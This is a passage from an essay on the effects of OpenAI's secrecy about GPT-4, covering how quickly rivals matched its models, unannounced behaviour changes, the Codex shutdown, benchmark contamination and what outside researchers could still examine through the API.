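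The company term also measures only the secrets that companies have kept, because if a secret leaks and everyone adopts it, it counts as shared progress in the equation.

A clean test would need two models of similar cost, launched into the same market, one with a published method and one without. Researchers could then compare how long well-equipped rivals took to match each. No such pair exists, but earlier cases give a rough comparison:

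| Model | Did OpenAI publish the method? | Who came close | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Mostly | Students | Under nine months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | AI21 Labs, then Meta | 14 and 23 months |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | Anthropic | Nearly 12 months |
| o1-preview, 2024 | No | DeepSeek | Four months |

Rivals took longest to match GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published almost everything except the weights and the data. Few companies wanted to spend millions on a language model in 2020, so the delay may reflect a lack of interest. But it shows that a lab can lead by a year or more without keeping its methods secret.

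The o1 case is more telling because the idea mattered more than the scale. A lab that already had a good model mainly needed to know how to train it to reason, which OpenAI had withheld. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 did not fully catch up. Secrecy delayed rivals by only a few months when they mainly lacked a method. It is hard to see why it would have delayed them much longer in 2023, when they also lacked chips and experience.

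The internal records of Google and Anthropic would be better evidence. They would show which experiments the labs ran only because they did not know what OpenAI had done, and how long those experiments took.

### What outsiders lost

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. OpenAI announced the June version but did not warn users about these changes.

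The study shows that a researcher or business relying on GPT-4 could get different results three months later without knowing why. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was getting worse, though many readers took it as proof of that. The June version's code failed mostly because it had formatting marks around it, and an early draft of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The June version also scored lower on Epoch's index, at 121.8 against 126.0, but the margins of error overlap.

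Changes of this kind also make research hard to repeat. In March 2023, the same month it launched GPT-4, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its programming model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, counted about 100 academic papers that had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers, but the decision was entirely its own because the model's weights were not downloadable and nobody outside could keep a copy.

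Secrecy about training data also keeps outsiders from properly checking whether a model scored well because it had memorised the test questions. Narayanan and Kapoor tried GPT-4 on easy Codeforces programming problems from 2021. It regularly solved those published before 5 September but none published after 12 September, close to the cutoff date for most of its training data. That pattern suggests memorisation. OpenAI had checked for overlap by searching the training data for short strings of text from test questions, but this method can miss reworded questions.

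Researchers may have contaminated some of the tests themselves. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers on OpenAI's models and found that the research in them had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to the company, mostly through ChatGPT's website. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on these conversations, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

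Some of these problems predated the secrecy of 2023. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights to itself since 2020, so it could already change or withdraw a model that researchers were using. The GPT-4 report also withheld details about the data and the scale of training. Researchers could still measure what the model did, but they had less chance of finding out why.

### The scrutiny that remained

OpenAI's defenders can reply that outsiders still learned a great deal about GPT-4. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of the model only because OpenAI kept both available through its API under dated names. Narayanan and Kapoor found signs of memorisation without seeing the training data, and Epoch's index depends on outsiders' ability to test closed models. The system card also gave researchers a list of known failures to investigate.

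Having only API access limits outsiders' safety research. They can find that a model behaves badly, but usually cannot examine its internal workings or learn whether the data or the fine-tuning is the cause. Outsiders also could not repeat most of the system card's tests on the early version of GPT-4, because OpenAI never released that version to the public.

Outsiders could examine GPT-4 in 2023 far more closely than Claude in 2022. Withholding a capability may do more to keep rivals from copying a model, but it leaves the public with almost no independent evidence about that capability.
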